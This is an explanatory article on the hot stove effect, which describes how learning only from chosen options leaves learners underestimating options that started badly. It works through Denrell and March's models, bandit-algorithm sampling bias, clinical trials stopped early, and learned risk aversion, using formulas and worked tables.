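# The hot stove effect and learning traps

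## Learning only from the options one chooses

The hot stove effect is a bias that arises when people, animals or organizations learn from experience. A learner who gets bad early results from an option tries it less often, or never again, and so goes on believing that it is worse than it is. The organizational researchers Denrell and March (2001) named the effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have since used it to explain why people avoid risks, distrust strangers and think poorly of groups they seldom meet. It is one of several learning traps, which are stable false beliefs that further experience does not correct, because holding them leads the learner to avoid the evidence against them.

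The hot stove effect takes its name from a passage in Mark Twain's *Following the Equator* (1897). The epigraph to chapter eleven warns readers to take from an experience "only the wisdom that is in it". It comes from Pudd'nhead Wilson's New Calendar, a collection of sayings that Twain credited to a fictional character, and describes a cat that sits down on a hot stove lid. She never sits on a hot lid again, which Twain approves of, "but also she will never sit down on a cold one anymore". Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues (2019), in *Information Sampling, Judgment, and the Environment*, confirm that Denrell and March took the name from this passage.

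The cat is right that the stove lid was hot and that it hurt her. But lids are sometimes cold, and she can find out whether one is hot or cold only by sitting on it. Because she no longer sits on lids, the cold ones can't change her mind, however many there are. Denrell and March saw the same problem wherever a learner repeats what worked and drops what did not.

### Selective feedback and the bandit problem

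Much everyday learning happens under selective feedback, which means that people learn the result of only the option they chose. The payoff that another option would have brought is called a forgone payoff, and it usually stays unknown. A diner who orders the fish, for example, doesn't find out how good the lamb would have been. An investor who passes over a share can look up its price a year later, but a manager who turns down an applicant seldom finds out how that person would have done. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a party guest who talks to the people who look approachable, has a pleasant time, and learns nothing about whether the conversations she skipped would have gone just as well.

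Researchers study such situations as bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option she picked. *Cautious Exploitation*, an article in *Organization Science*, illustrates the term with a gambler in a casino whose machines differ in how well they pay. Even a good machine often pays nothing, so the gambler learns little from a single pull. In a simple laboratory version, Vanlooy and colleagues had participants draw colored balls from either of two bags, and in one experiment one of the colors earned points. The bags held the same mixture, but participants could discover this only by drawing from both, because a draw from one bag revealed nothing about the other.

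Every choice in a bandit problem serves two competing purposes. Exploitation means choosing the option that now looks best, and exploration means choosing an option in order to learn about it. March wrote in 1991 of "the exploration of new possibilities and the exploitation of old certainties", and researchers on organizations still use his terms. Someone who tries a doubtful machine passes up a good one, so exploration gives up some reward now for knowledge that helps later, if at all. People sometimes accept that loss because they want to know. Vanlooy and colleagues argue, however, that the wish for a pleasant outcome, or for avoiding an unpleasant one, usually comes first and sends people back to what they already like.

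### Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

Suppose a restaurant is average, with good nights and bad ones. A diner who first comes on a good night overrates it, but she returns, eats a few ordinary dinners and lowers her opinion. Another diner first comes on a bad night and underrates it. He does not return, so nothing raises his opinion. The hot stove effect depends on this difference, which Denrell and Le Mens (2023) illustrate with restaurants in *The Hot Stove Effect*. Learners try an overestimated option again and correct their error, but they avoid an underestimated option and so never learn that it is better than they thought. Even if the two errors are equally common at first, most of the errors that remain after a while are underestimates.

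Vanlooy and colleagues name two conditions for this asymmetry: the learner sees an option's results only by choosing it, and she chooses based on the results she expects. The asymmetry weakens when either condition does. If the disappointed diner's employer books every team dinner at the restaurant he dislikes, for example, he keeps getting new evidence about it. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this line of research, says that friends and bosses do much to undo the bias by drawing people into activities they would otherwise have avoided. In the limiting case, described by Le Mens and colleagues, the chance of trying an option does not depend at all on what the learner thinks of it, and estimates of that option are correct on average.

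The effect also requires that an option's payoffs vary. *Cautious Exploitation* contrasts Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament with a firm's search for a good way to organize product development. Edison had a huge number of materials to try, but a single test of each was close to decisive, because the filament either gave enough light or did not. The firm has a harder time judging what it has tried, because even a very effective process sometimes produces a failure. Bad luck can make a good option look bad only when results are noisy. The resulting mistake is an error of omission, in which the learner fails to persist with a good option. Writing on organizational learning has focused more on the opposite mistake, the competency trap, in which a firm sticks with an inferior practice because it has grown skilled at it.

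### A worked example

Suppose a sure option always pays 0 and a risky option pays +10 or -10 with equal chance. Both pay 0 on average, so neither is better. The learner knows what the sure option pays but not what the risky one pays. She starts with the risky option, keeps a running average of its payoffs, and switches to the sure option for good once that average falls below 0.

On the first try, half of all learners receive -10. Their average is now below 0, so they quit. The other half receive +10 and continue. After a second try their average is either +10 or 0, so none of them quit. One learner in eight wins once, then loses twice, and quits after the third try with an average of -3.3. A learner always quits as soon as her losses outnumber her wins by one. Her total is then -10, so her final belief is -10 divided by the number of tries.

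| Quits after | Share of learners | Final belief about the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 try | 1/2 | -10 |
| 3 tries | 1/8 | -3.3 |
| 5 tries | 1/16 | -2 |
| 7 tries | 5/128 | -1.4 |
| 9 tries or more | 35/128 | between -1.1 and 0 |

Every learner quits in the end, because a long enough run of fair coin tosses is certain to put losses one ahead at some point. Weighting each final belief by the share of learners who hold it gives the mean:

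$$-10\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{C_k}{(2k+1)\,2^{2k+1}}=-10\left(\frac{\pi}{2}-1\right)\approx-5.7$$

Here $C_k$ is the number of ways to order $k$ wins and $k$ losses so that losses never outnumber wins at any point (1, 1, 2, 5 and so on), and $2k+1$ is the number of tries before quitting. The option's true value is 0. Nearly nine-tenths of the shortfall comes from learners who quit after a single try.

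Learners who win on the first try believe that the risky option is worth +10. About 8 percent of all learners are still trying it after 100 rounds, and by then experience has removed most of their error, bringing their average belief down to about +1.2. Learners who lost on the first try still believe that the option is worth -10, because they never tried it again. If they could see its outcomes after they stopped choosing it, their average belief would also drift toward 0.

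In this example the false belief doesn't reduce the learner's payoff, since the two options are equally good. If the risky option instead yields +11 or -9, it is worth 1 more per round on average than the sure one. Half of all learners still quit it after one try, now believing the better option is worth -9.

### What the effect does not require

Late in the process, nearly all of these learners choose the sure option because they underestimate the gamble's average payoff. An observer might call them risk averse, but risk aversion usually means preferring a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average while knowing the odds. The learner in the example compares only averages, so she would be indifferent between the two options if she knew the true odds.

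The learner in the example gives the loss of 10 and the gain of 10 equal weight, so her behavior does not depend on losses hurting more than gains please. Many psychologists hold that people do weigh bad events more heavily than good ones, and someone who does so will presumably abandon risky options sooner. The example does not require losses at all. If every payoff is raised by 10, the sure option pays 10 and the risky one pays 20 or 0. A learner who quits once her average falls below 10 then behaves exactly as before, though she never loses anything.

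The learner in the example has no negativity bias, which *Investigation of Biases and Compensatory Strategies*, a study of how people sort cards under uncertainty, defines as a tendency to remember negative feedback more strongly than positive feedback. She remembers every result and weights them all equally. According to *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Erev and Barron proposed a rival account in 2005, in which people rely on their most recent experiences and this reliance produces the effect when they see only the payoffs they obtain. A learner who counted only her latest result would quit at her first loss, always believing -10, so the mean final belief would be -10 instead of -5.7. The equal-weight learner makes the same error, however, so recency can worsen the effect but is not necessary for it. Denrell and March also found that the hot stove bias shrinks when learners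 recall their experience less reliably.

Le Mens and colleagues use a distinction from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon between two stages of judgment, in which a person first obtains a sample of information from the world and the mind then processes it. Most explanations of biased judgment attribute the bias to the second stage, whereas the hot stove effect arises from the sample itself. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, stresses that biased beliefs result even when the learner simply takes an average, and Denrell and Le Mens add that even a rational procedure can be subject to the bias.

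The other causes may still operate in real people. One way to tell them apart from the hot stove effect is to show people the forgone payoffs, because the effect disappears once learners see the results of options they did not choose. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compares choices with and without this information in a task where one option became either better or worse. With feedback on their own choices only, participants in the second period picked the better option 44 percent of the time when the change was an improvement and 67 percent when it was a decline. With forgone payoffs also shown, the figures were 52 and 64 percent, so the gap fell from 23 points to 12. Selective feedback seems to account for part of people's slowness to notice that something has improved, and some other cause has to account for the rest.

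### Origins in the study of organizations

Around 1900, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike concluded from experiments with animals that an animal tends to repeat actions that brought satisfaction and to drop those that brought discomfort. He called this the law of effect, and it is among the oldest findings in psychology. The hot stove effect is a side effect of this tendency, which Denrell and Le Mens call usually adaptive.

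March (1928–2018), who taught at Stanford University and worked across political science, sociology and economics, spent much of his career studying how organizations learn. *Cautious Exploitation* places the 2001 paper in a line of models that runs from Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in 1955 through Levinthal and March in 1981. In these models, each new result moves a belief part of the way toward that result. March came close to the 2001 paper's argument in 1996, when he used simulations to show that learners who turn away from options with poor past outcomes can end up behaving as if they were averse to risk and, in other conditions, as if they sought it (recounted in Denrell 2007, *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*).

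Denrell and March began their paper with the common view that people and institutions are risk averse and resist change. The usual explanation is that individuals, organizations and whole cultures have traits such as a dislike of uncertainty or an unwillingness to change. Denrell and March argued instead that any process that reproduces success becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, whatever the character of the learner. They singled out risky options and novel ones. A risky option has variable payoffs, so it has more room for an unlucky start. A novel option often starts badly because beginners do poorly at things they would do well with practice.

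Denrell and March meant the argument to cover competitive selection as well as learning. Suppose that firms copy the practices of successful firms and that failing firms close. A practice whose first adopters happen to be unlucky then disappears before anyone can see its merits, even though no manager has formed a false belief about it. An industry could become cautious in this way even if no one in it is cautious.

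Anything that weakens the tendency to repeat past successes, such as slower learning, therefore gives risky and new options a better chance. But Denrell and March warned that a learner who is slow to give up a good option after bad luck is also slow to give up one that is bad and will stay bad.

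## Why a plain average of experience comes out too low

The learner in the coin-toss example gave up the risky option entirely, but many learners react less drastically to a disappointment. In Denrell's example, an animal that prefers plant A to plant B still comes across some of B while searching for A, so it keeps learning about B, but more slowly. Earlier theory on the hot stove effect assumed complete avoidance. Denrell dropped that assumption and proved that taking a smaller sample after a disappointment is enough to pull the learner's average below the true value.

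### The two-period model

In Denrell's model, a learner tries one option over two periods. Its payoffs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the first period she draws $k$ payoffs and takes their average, $\bar{x}_1$. If this average is above a cutoff $c$, which can represent the payoff available elsewhere, she draws $h$ more payoffs in the second period. Otherwise she draws a smaller number, $l$. Her final belief, $\bar{x}_2$, is the plain average of all the payoffs from both periods.

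If the learner fixed her sample size in advance, her final average would be 0 in expectation. With the sample size depending on $\bar{x}_1$, the expected value is

$$E[\bar{x}_2]=-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{kc^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose the learner takes two draws, then ten more if the average of the first two is positive and one more if it is not ($k=2$, $h=10$, $l=1$, $c=0$). With a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is -0.141. Denrell also reports that 58.7 percent of such learners end with an average below 0.

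If the learner's first two payoffs average +1, they total +2. She then makes ten more draws, which add 0 in expectation, so her final average should be about 2/12, or +1/6. If the first two payoffs average -1, they total -2. She then makes only one more draw, which also adds 0 in expectation, so her final average should be about -2/3. The two starts are equally likely, but the bad one leaves an error four times as large.

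The average of +1/6 and -2/3 is -1/4, so a starting error of size 1 produces a bias of -1/4. The average size of the starting error in this example is 0.564, and a quarter of that is 0.141, which agrees with the formula.

The payoffs have a true mean of 0. Learners with a good start end with an average of +0.094 over 12 draws, for a total of +1.13, while learners with a bad start end with an average of -0.376 over 3 draws, for a total of -1.13. Pooling all the learners' draws therefore gives the correct average, 0. The bias appears when each learner's belief is counted equally, regardless of how many draws it is based on.

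### The general proof

Neither the normal distribution nor the single cutoff matters for the direction of the bias. Let the payoffs have any distribution with mean $u$, and let the number of second-period draws, $n$, depend on the first average in any way. Given $\bar{x}_1$, the first period contributes a total of $k\bar{x}_1$ and the second an expected total of $nu$. Dividing by the number of draws gives

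$$E[\bar{x}_2\mid\bar{x}_1]=\frac{k\bar{x}_1+nu}{k+n}=u+\frac{k}{k+n}(\bar{x}_1-u)$$

So a fraction $k/(k+n)$ of the first period's error survives, and the fraction is larger when $n$ is small. The next step is to average over all possible first periods. The error $\bar{x}_1-u$ is 0 on average, so the expected value of its product with $1/(k+n)$ equals the covariance of $\bar{x}_1$ and $1/(k+n)$. (A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.) This gives

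$$E[\bar{x}_2]=u+k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1,\frac{1}{k+n}\right)$$

If a better first average leads to more draws, then $1/(k+n)$ falls as $\bar{x}_1$ rises, so the covariance is negative and the expected final average lies below $u$. This is Denrell's first theorem. His appendix omits the factor $k$ from the covariance term, which does not affect the sign but would halve the bias in the example to -0.07, contradicting his formula.

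Denrell's second theorem shows that most learners end below the true mean when the payoff distribution is symmetric with a single peak. This adds to the finding of a low average belief, which a few very low beliefs could produce by themselves. The proof uses the fact that a sum of many draws is more likely to exceed any given amount than a sum of few. Ten further draws are therefore more likely to reverse a good start than one further draw is to reverse a bad one. In the example, about 37 percent of the learners who start above 0 finish below it, while 20 percent of those who start below 0 finish above it.

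These rates put the exact share of learners below 0 at 58.5 percent. When the cutoff is 0, this share does not depend on the spread of payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by 5 multiplies every average by 5 and changes no signs. So Denrell's figures of 0.587 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.583 for a standard deviation of 5 differ only because of simulation noise.

The third theorem is about learners who give recent results more weight. Such a learner moves her belief a fraction $b$ of the way toward each new payoff. After $n$ further payoffs, her first-period belief keeps a weight of $(1-b)^n$, which replaces $k/(k+n)$ in the proof. With $b=0.5$, an early belief keeps half its weight after one more payoff and less than a thousandth after ten. An early disappointment followed by few tries therefore still keeps more weight than an early success followed by many, provided that the learner's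 initial belief was correct. A Bayesian learner, who would discount an average based on three draws, is a more complicated case.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The bias depends on the sample sizes through the difference between $1/(k+l)$ and $1/(k+h)$. These are the weights of a single early payoff in the final average after a bad start and after a good one. The table below varies only $l$, the number of draws after a bad start, and fixes $k=2$, $h=10$, $c=0$ and $\sigma=1$.

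| Further draws after a bad start | Expected final average | Share of learners below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.235 | 68.3% |
| 1 | -0.141 | 58.5% |
| 2 | -0.094 | 55.8% |
| 5 | -0.034 | 52.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +0.021 | 48.2% |

The bias is largest when learners stop completely after a bad start, but it persists whenever they take fewer than ten more draws. The first of these draws removes two-fifths of the bias, more than any later one. The number of draws after a good start matters little once it is large. If learners with a good start kept drawing forever, and those with a bad start still took one more draw, the bias would grow only from -0.141 to -0.188.

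The bias also grows with the spread of payoffs. With a cutoff of 0, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so raising the standard deviation from 1 to 5 changes the bias from -0.141 to -0.705. A wider spread makes the first averages more extreme in both directions, but later draws correct only the high ones thoroughly.

The exponential term in the formula depends on how far the cutoff is from the option's true mean. With $\sigma=1$, a cutoff of 1 reduces the bias to -0.052, and a cutoff of 2 nearly eliminates it. A cutoff of -1 has the same effect as a cutoff of +1. When the cutoff is far from the mean, nearly all learners take the same number of further draws, so luck in the first period has little influence on how much they sample. The bias is greatest when the option is close in value to the alternative, because a few lucky or unlucky payoffs then decide what the learner does next.

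### When the bias reverses

The last row of the table shows the opposite bias. If bad results prompt more sampling than good ones, the covariance in the proof becomes positive and the final average comes out too high. For example, a teacher who retests only the students who did badly will dilute their unlucky scores but leave the other students' lucky scores unchanged. If ten draws follow a bad start and one follows a good start, the reverse of the main example, the expected average is +0.141.

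Stopping on good news has a similar effect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, express the bias of an option's average $\hat{\mu}$ through the total number of draws $N$:

$$E[\hat{\mu}]-\mu=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mu},N)}{E[N]}$$

Here $\mu$ is the option's true mean. The formula follows because the expected total payoff equals the true mean times the expected number of draws, which is also why the pooled average above came out right. Whether the plain average comes out too high or too low depends on whether high averages go with few draws or with many. Someone who tosses a fair coin until the first head always ends on a head, and the runs with the highest share of heads are the shortest. Her share of heads averages about 69 percent across runs, by a formula that Shin and colleagues give for this case. Reporting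 an option because its average looks high also pushes the reported average up.

Medical trials sometimes stop early because the treatment seems to work. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of treatments meant to prevent events such as strokes. Each trial had one interim check, and about 47,000 crossed the threshold for stopping early. In those trials, the treatment's true reduction in risk was roughly two-thirds of the observed reduction, and the median overestimate was 14.9 percentage points. These figures overstate the error across all trials with a stopping rule, because they cover only the trials that stopped on good results.

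Doctors also stop trials for futility, when interim results suggest that the trial will not show a benefit, and this is closer to the hot stove effect. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, such trials can substantially underestimate the treatment's effect, although the overall bias is often small because few trials stop. The survey also summarizes work by Schou and Marschner, who studied trials with a rule for stopping early for benefit. They found that a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials, gives an "essentially unbiased" estimate if it includes the trials that stopped early. Meta-analyses usually give larger trials more weight, so this result resembles the pooling of draws in the two-period model.

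### Several options at once

Denrell's learner compares a single option with a fixed cutoff. In a bandit problem, several options compete for the same tries, but underestimating one does not have to mean overestimating another. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that the learner's average for every option is too low in expectation, or at best correct, under two conditions. First, a higher average for an option must never make her less likely to pick it. Second, when she does not pick an option, its past payoffs must not affect which of the others she picks.

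In the smallest case that Nie and colleagues consider, there are two options that each pay 1 or 0. The learner tries both once, then gives a third try to the one that did better, or to the first option if they tie. If each option pays 1 half the time, the expected average of each is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. This happens because a bad first result remains an option's whole average if the other option gets the third try, while the first result of the option that gets it is averaged with a new one. Nie and colleagues also found that the better option can have the larger bias. If the first option pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, the formulas give biases of -0.036 and -0.008.

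If every estimate is too low by a similar amount, the learner may still rank the options correctly and choose the right one. She is worse off when an unlucky run lowers her estimate of a good option so far that she stops picking it.

### Thin sampling and abandonment

Denrell points out that the bias disappears in the long run, because an average of enough payoffs converges on the true mean. A few bad draws at the start would therefore seem to matter little to a learner with plenty of time.

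This objection is largely correct for a learner who never stops sampling. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) prove in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* that an option's average converges on its true mean if the number of draws from that option grows without limit, however the learner chooses when to draw.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out how quickly the bias then fades. One of the rules they study, UCB1, adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest sum. The bonus is larger for options with few tries and grows slowly with time, so even an option that looks poor eventually gets another try. For an inferior option, the bias shrinks in proportion to one over its number of tries. Chance error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of that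 number, so it soon exceeds the bias. If there is a single best option, its bias shrinks even faster than that of an inferior one.

When two options tie for best, the bias is small but shrinks slowly relative to the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an average. Suppose both options pay 1 or 0 with equal chance. The main term in Wang and colleagues' formula gives a bias of about 0.12 standard errors after 10,000 rounds and about 0.10 after a million. More exploration would reduce the bias faster, but among rules of this type, halving it relative to the standard error means losing about four times as much reward by choosing inferior options.

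Abandonment is different because the learner's number of draws stops growing. Shin and colleagues give an example in which a learner drops an option for good if its first payoff is among the most extreme 5 percent, high or low, and otherwise stays with it forever. The expected number of draws grows without limit because 95 percent of learners stay, but the other 5 percent permanently keep an estimate about two standard deviations or more from the truth. An observer looking only at average experience would wrongly conclude that everyone had learned the option's value.

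Nie and colleagues simulated two learning rules on three options with true means of 2, 1.5 and 1. A greedy rule always picked the option with the highest average so far, while a rule called lil' UCB gave a bonus to options that had been tried less. Over 500 rounds, the bias in the best option's average went quickly to 0 under lil' UCB. Under the greedy rule it leveled off below 0, because some runs had an unlucky start with the best option and then stayed with a worse one. Wang and colleagues also note that a greedy learner can abandon the best option permanently, after which its losses grow in proportion to time.

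Even if a learner never abandons the option, the long-run accuracy of her belief depends on her using a plain average. If she instead always moves her belief a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest payoff, past evidence never accumulates enough to make the belief settle. Suppose that payoffs are symmetric around 0, and that she tries the option every round while her belief is above 0 but only one round in ten, on average, while it is below. In the long run, half of her updates leave her belief below 0, and each of those beliefs lasts ten times as long, on average, as one above 0. She therefore underestimates the option in about 91 percent of rounds.

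If a learner does keep a plain average, her recovery from bad early payoffs depends on how often she tries the option. If her first two payoffs average -1 and the true mean is 0, she needs 18 more draws before her expected average reaches -0.1. After two bad dinners at a restaurant, that takes about four months if she eats there every week and 18 years if she returns once a year. If she never returns, her opinion doesn't change.

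## How pessimistic beliefs produce risk aversion

The learner in the coin-toss example seemed averse to risk, although she compared only averages. March's 1996 simulations showed the same behavior, and Denrell developed a formal theory of it in 2007. In his theory, a risk-neutral learner, who cares only about average payoffs, can come to prefer a sure option to a risky one with the same average and a symmetric spread of payoffs. A model with one rule for updating beliefs and one for choosing is enough to show why.

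### A learner who compares only averages

Suppose the sure option always pays 0 and the learner knows this. The risky option's payoffs are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the learner holds a belief $z$ about their average. After each try she gives the new payoff $x$ a weight of $b$, so her new belief is $(1-b)z+bx$. In rounds when she takes the sure option, her belief stays where it was. She picks the risky option with probability

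$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-Sz)}$$

Here $S$ measures how strongly her belief governs her choice. With $S=1$, she picks the risky option 50 percent of the time if she believes it is worth 0, 88 percent if she believes it is worth +2, and 12 percent if she believes it is worth -2. Neither rule penalizes variance. If she believes two gambles are both worth +1, she is equally likely to accept either, even if one has a much larger spread.

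### How long each belief lasts

Leave out the rounds in which the learner takes the sure option, and count her belief once after each try. Every try shrinks the old belief's distance from $m$ by a factor of $1-b$ and adds $b$ times the new payoff's distance from $m$. In the long run these two effects balance, so the variance $v$ of her beliefs satisfies $v=(1-b)^2v+b^2s^2$. Solving for $v$ gives

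$$v=\frac{s^2b}{2-b}$$

Counted this way, her beliefs are normally distributed around $m$, so they are correct on average.

Her beliefs about the option are too low when averaged over every round. A belief $z$ lasts until she next tries the option, which takes $1+\exp(-Sz)$ rounds on average. With $S=1$, a belief of +2 lasts 1.1 rounds and a belief of -2 lasts 8.4. If the option is really worth 0, a try is equally likely to leave her with either belief, but she holds the low one more than seven times as long.

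The average wait between tries is $1+\exp(-Sm+S^2v/2)$, by the standard formula for the mean of an exponential of a normal variable. Each wait ends in exactly one try, so the long-run share of rounds in which she picks the risky option is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-Sm+S^2v/2)}$$

Her mean belief, weighting each belief by how long it lasts, is $m-Sv(1-P)$. This is below the true mean whenever the payoffs vary and she learns from them at all.

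Suppose both options are worth 0 on average, with $s=2$ and $S=1$. A learner who knew this would pick each half the time.

| Weight on the newest payoff ($b$) | Share of risky choices | Mean belief about the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | -0.11 |
| 0.2 | 44% | -0.25 |
| 0.5 | 34% | -0.88 |
| 1 | 12% | -3.52 |

The learner in the last row bases her belief about the option entirely on her latest payoff from it. One bad payoff can make her avoid the option for a long time, even though any single payoff is weak evidence about it.

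An observer could also mistake her for someone who dislikes risk, because the formula for $P$ is the original choice rule with the belief $z$ replaced by $m-Sv/2$. She picks the risky option exactly as often as a person who knows its true average and subtracts $Sv/2$ as a penalty for variance. With $b=0.5$ the penalty is 0.67, so the risky option's average payoff has to be 0.67 higher per round than the sure one's before she picks the two equally often. If it is only 0.5 higher, she picks the risky option in 46 percent of rounds and the sure option, which is worse on average, in the rest.

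Economists often describe risk-averse people with a penalty proportional to the variance, like this one. Choice shares from this task alone therefore can't show whether the penalty comes from a person's tastes or from how she learns. But the penalty in this model depends on $b$ and $S$, so it changes with the learning process even if her tastes stay the same.

### The same result with a plain average

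Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that a learner who takes a plain average and never stops trying the option can become completely risk averse, even though she eventually learns the option's true value.

Epsilon-greedy is a simple and widely used algorithm for bandit problems. In most rounds it picks the option with the highest average payoff so far, and in a small fraction of rounds it picks at random. In one example, it chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays +1 or -1 with equal chance. If the random picks become rarer over time but never stop, the probability that the algorithm picks the sure option approaches 1.

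The proof tracks the running total of the gamble's payoffs. When the total is above 0, the algorithm picks the gamble in almost every round, so the total keeps changing and soon has a chance to fall. When the total is below 0, it changes only when the algorithm picks the gamble at random, so it can stay negative for a very long time. The average payoff may by then be extremely close to 0, but a greedy choice depends only on its sign.

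The size of the effect can be calculated if the algorithm keeps picking at random in one round out of ten. Half of those picks land on the gamble, so the algorithm picks the gamble, and the total changes, in 95 percent of rounds when the total is above 0 and in 5 percent when it is below. A random walk that takes 19 times as many steps typically travels about 4.4 times as far (the square root of 19), so positive totals are about 4.4 times as large as negative ones. Because the gamble is fair, the expected total stays at 0, so negative totals must be about 4.4 times as common. In the long run, the average is negative about 81 percent of the time, and the algorithm picks the gamble in about 22 percent of rounds.

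The two options are equally good here, so this preference doesn't lower the average payoff. But Haupt and Narayanan found that the preference also persists for a while when the gamble has the higher average. When they replaced the sure payoff with one that varied less than the gamble, the algorithm still favored the steadier option, though no longer completely.

They also proved that either of two corrections restores risk neutrality, by which they mean that the algorithm ends up picking equally good options equally often. One correction divides each payoff by the square root of the probability that the algorithm would pick that option. Payoffs from times when the algorithm was unlikely to pick the gamble then count for more, which makes up for their scarcity. Their proof covers two options, one with a sure payoff, and requires enough randomness in the picks. The other correction adds a bonus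 to the average of any option with few tries, as UCB1 does. Neither correction adjusts for variance, because the algorithm had no built-in preference about it.

### Slower, less precise and more forgetful learning

Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learning is slower or less precise, or when learners forget more. In the model above, slower learning means a smaller $b$, and less precise learning can mean a smaller $S$, which makes choices follow beliefs less closely. The next table gives the share of rounds in which each of four learners picks a risky option when its true average is 0, +1 or -1, again with $s=2$ and a sure payoff of 0.

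| Learner | Risky option worth 0 | Worth +1 | Worth -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ($b=0.5$, $S=1$) | 34% | 58% | 16% |
| Slower ($b=0.1$, $S=1$) | 47% | 71% | 25% |
| Less precise ($b=0.5$, $S=0.5$) | 46% | 58% | 34% |
| More precise ($b=0.5$, $S=2$) | 6% | 34% | 1% |

Slower learning helps because a single bad payoff moves the belief less. Beliefs then vary less around the truth, so the learner is less likely to get stuck with a very low one.

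The learner in the last row follows her beliefs closely and almost entirely avoids the option worth -1. But she also picks the option worth +1 in only a third of rounds, because after an unlucky run she stays away much longer than the others do. With $b=0.5$, a learner picks this option at most 59 percent of the time, when $S=0.75$. Acting more decisively on her beliefs would help if they were accurate, but here it also delays the evidence that could correct them.

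Forgetting shortens the waits that low beliefs cause. Suppose the learner believes that an option is worth -3, with $S=1$, so that her next try comes after 21 rounds on average. Suppose also that in each round without a try there is a 5 percent chance that she forgets her experience and returns to a belief of 0. Her average wait then falls to less than 12 rounds. Forgetting has little effect on high beliefs, because she usually tries the option again before she forgets. It mostly removes low beliefs, which otherwise last the longest.

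These remedies also make learners persist longer with poor options, as Denrell and March warned. The table's last column shows part of this effect, since the slower learner picks the option worth -1 in 25 percent of rounds instead of 16. The forgetful learner goes back to an option that really is worth -3 just as soon as to one that only seemed that bad.

On these long-run figures, the slower learner still does better if good and bad options are equally common. Compared with the baseline, she earns 0.13 more per round when the option is worth +1 and loses 0.09 more when it is worth -1. But she loses more while she is still learning what an option is worth. Suppose she starts by believing that an option is worth +3 when it is worth -1. With $b=0.5$, her expected belief falls to 0 after two tries. With $b=0.1$, it takes about 13 tries, with an average loss of 1 on each. If options often turned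 bad, a slow learner would take these losses repeatedly.

### New options that improve with practice

The bias against new options can arise without bad luck. Suppose an activity pays -4 on the first try, and the payoff rises by 1 with each try until it reaches +2 on the seventh, where it stays. The learner initially expects a payoff of 0 and can always take a sure payoff of 0 instead. Each payoff accurately reflects how well she does at that moment, but the early ones understate how well she could do with practice.

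With $b=0.5$ and $S=1$, her belief drops to -2 after one try and to -2.5 after two. She then waits 13 rounds on average before the third try, and she doesn't reach the seventh until about round 45. A slower learner with $b=0.1$ reaches the seventh try at about round 20, because her belief never falls below -0.82. She needs more tries to notice that she has become good at the activity: her belief rises above 0 only after her ninth try, compared with the sixth for the faster learner. But she finishes those nine tries by about round 24, while the faster learner needs 43 rounds for six.

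Avoiding the activity does more harm here than avoiding an ordinary gamble, because it also delays the practice that would make the activity worthwhile. This example doesn't include forgetting, but if skill faded during the long waits between attempts, the faster learner might never become good at the activity.

### Gains, losses and moving targets

March's 1996 simulations produced risk seeking as well as risk aversion. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) describes his learner as a stimulus-response learner, meaning that good results strengthen its tendency to repeat an action and bad results weaken it. Such a learner tends to avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses. In the model above, by contrast, adding the same amount to every payoff, or subtracting it, changes nothing.

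A much simpler learner than March's shows where the difference comes from. She repeats an option after a gain, switches after a loss and tosses a coin after a payoff of 0. When she chooses between a sure +1 and a gamble between +2 and 0, she ends up with the sure option, because she may switch after each 0 from the gamble but repeats the sure gain forever once she takes it. When she chooses between a sure -1 and a gamble between -2 and 0, she switches every time she takes the sure loss but only three times in four after the gamble, so she picks the gamble in 57 percent of rounds. She compares each payoff with 0 and doesn't consider whether the other option would have been better.

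March warned that adaptive aspirations would be "a more complicated problem", which DellaVigna and LiCalzi then studied. Their learner sets her target at the average of her own past payoffs and picks the option most likely to meet it. She prefers a narrow spread of payoffs when her target is below what the options usually pay, and a wide spread when it is above. If all payoffs are symmetric, she eventually chooses the option with the highest average as her target settles. Her attitudes to gains and losses remain, but they no longer affect her choice.

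This casts doubt on a fixed target as a lasting source of risk aversion. It casts less doubt on the hot stove effect, because DellaVigna and LiCalzi's learner knows the odds of every option from the start. She has no false belief to correct, and she loses no information about an option by avoiding it.

### Learned caution or an inborn preference

The main rival explanation is that people simply prefer safety, perhaps because evolution favored ancestors who did. Both explanations can account for the same choice shares, so a test has to change something that affects only one of them. Showing learners the payoffs of the options they didn't choose removes the hot stove effect but leaves a dislike of risk in place.

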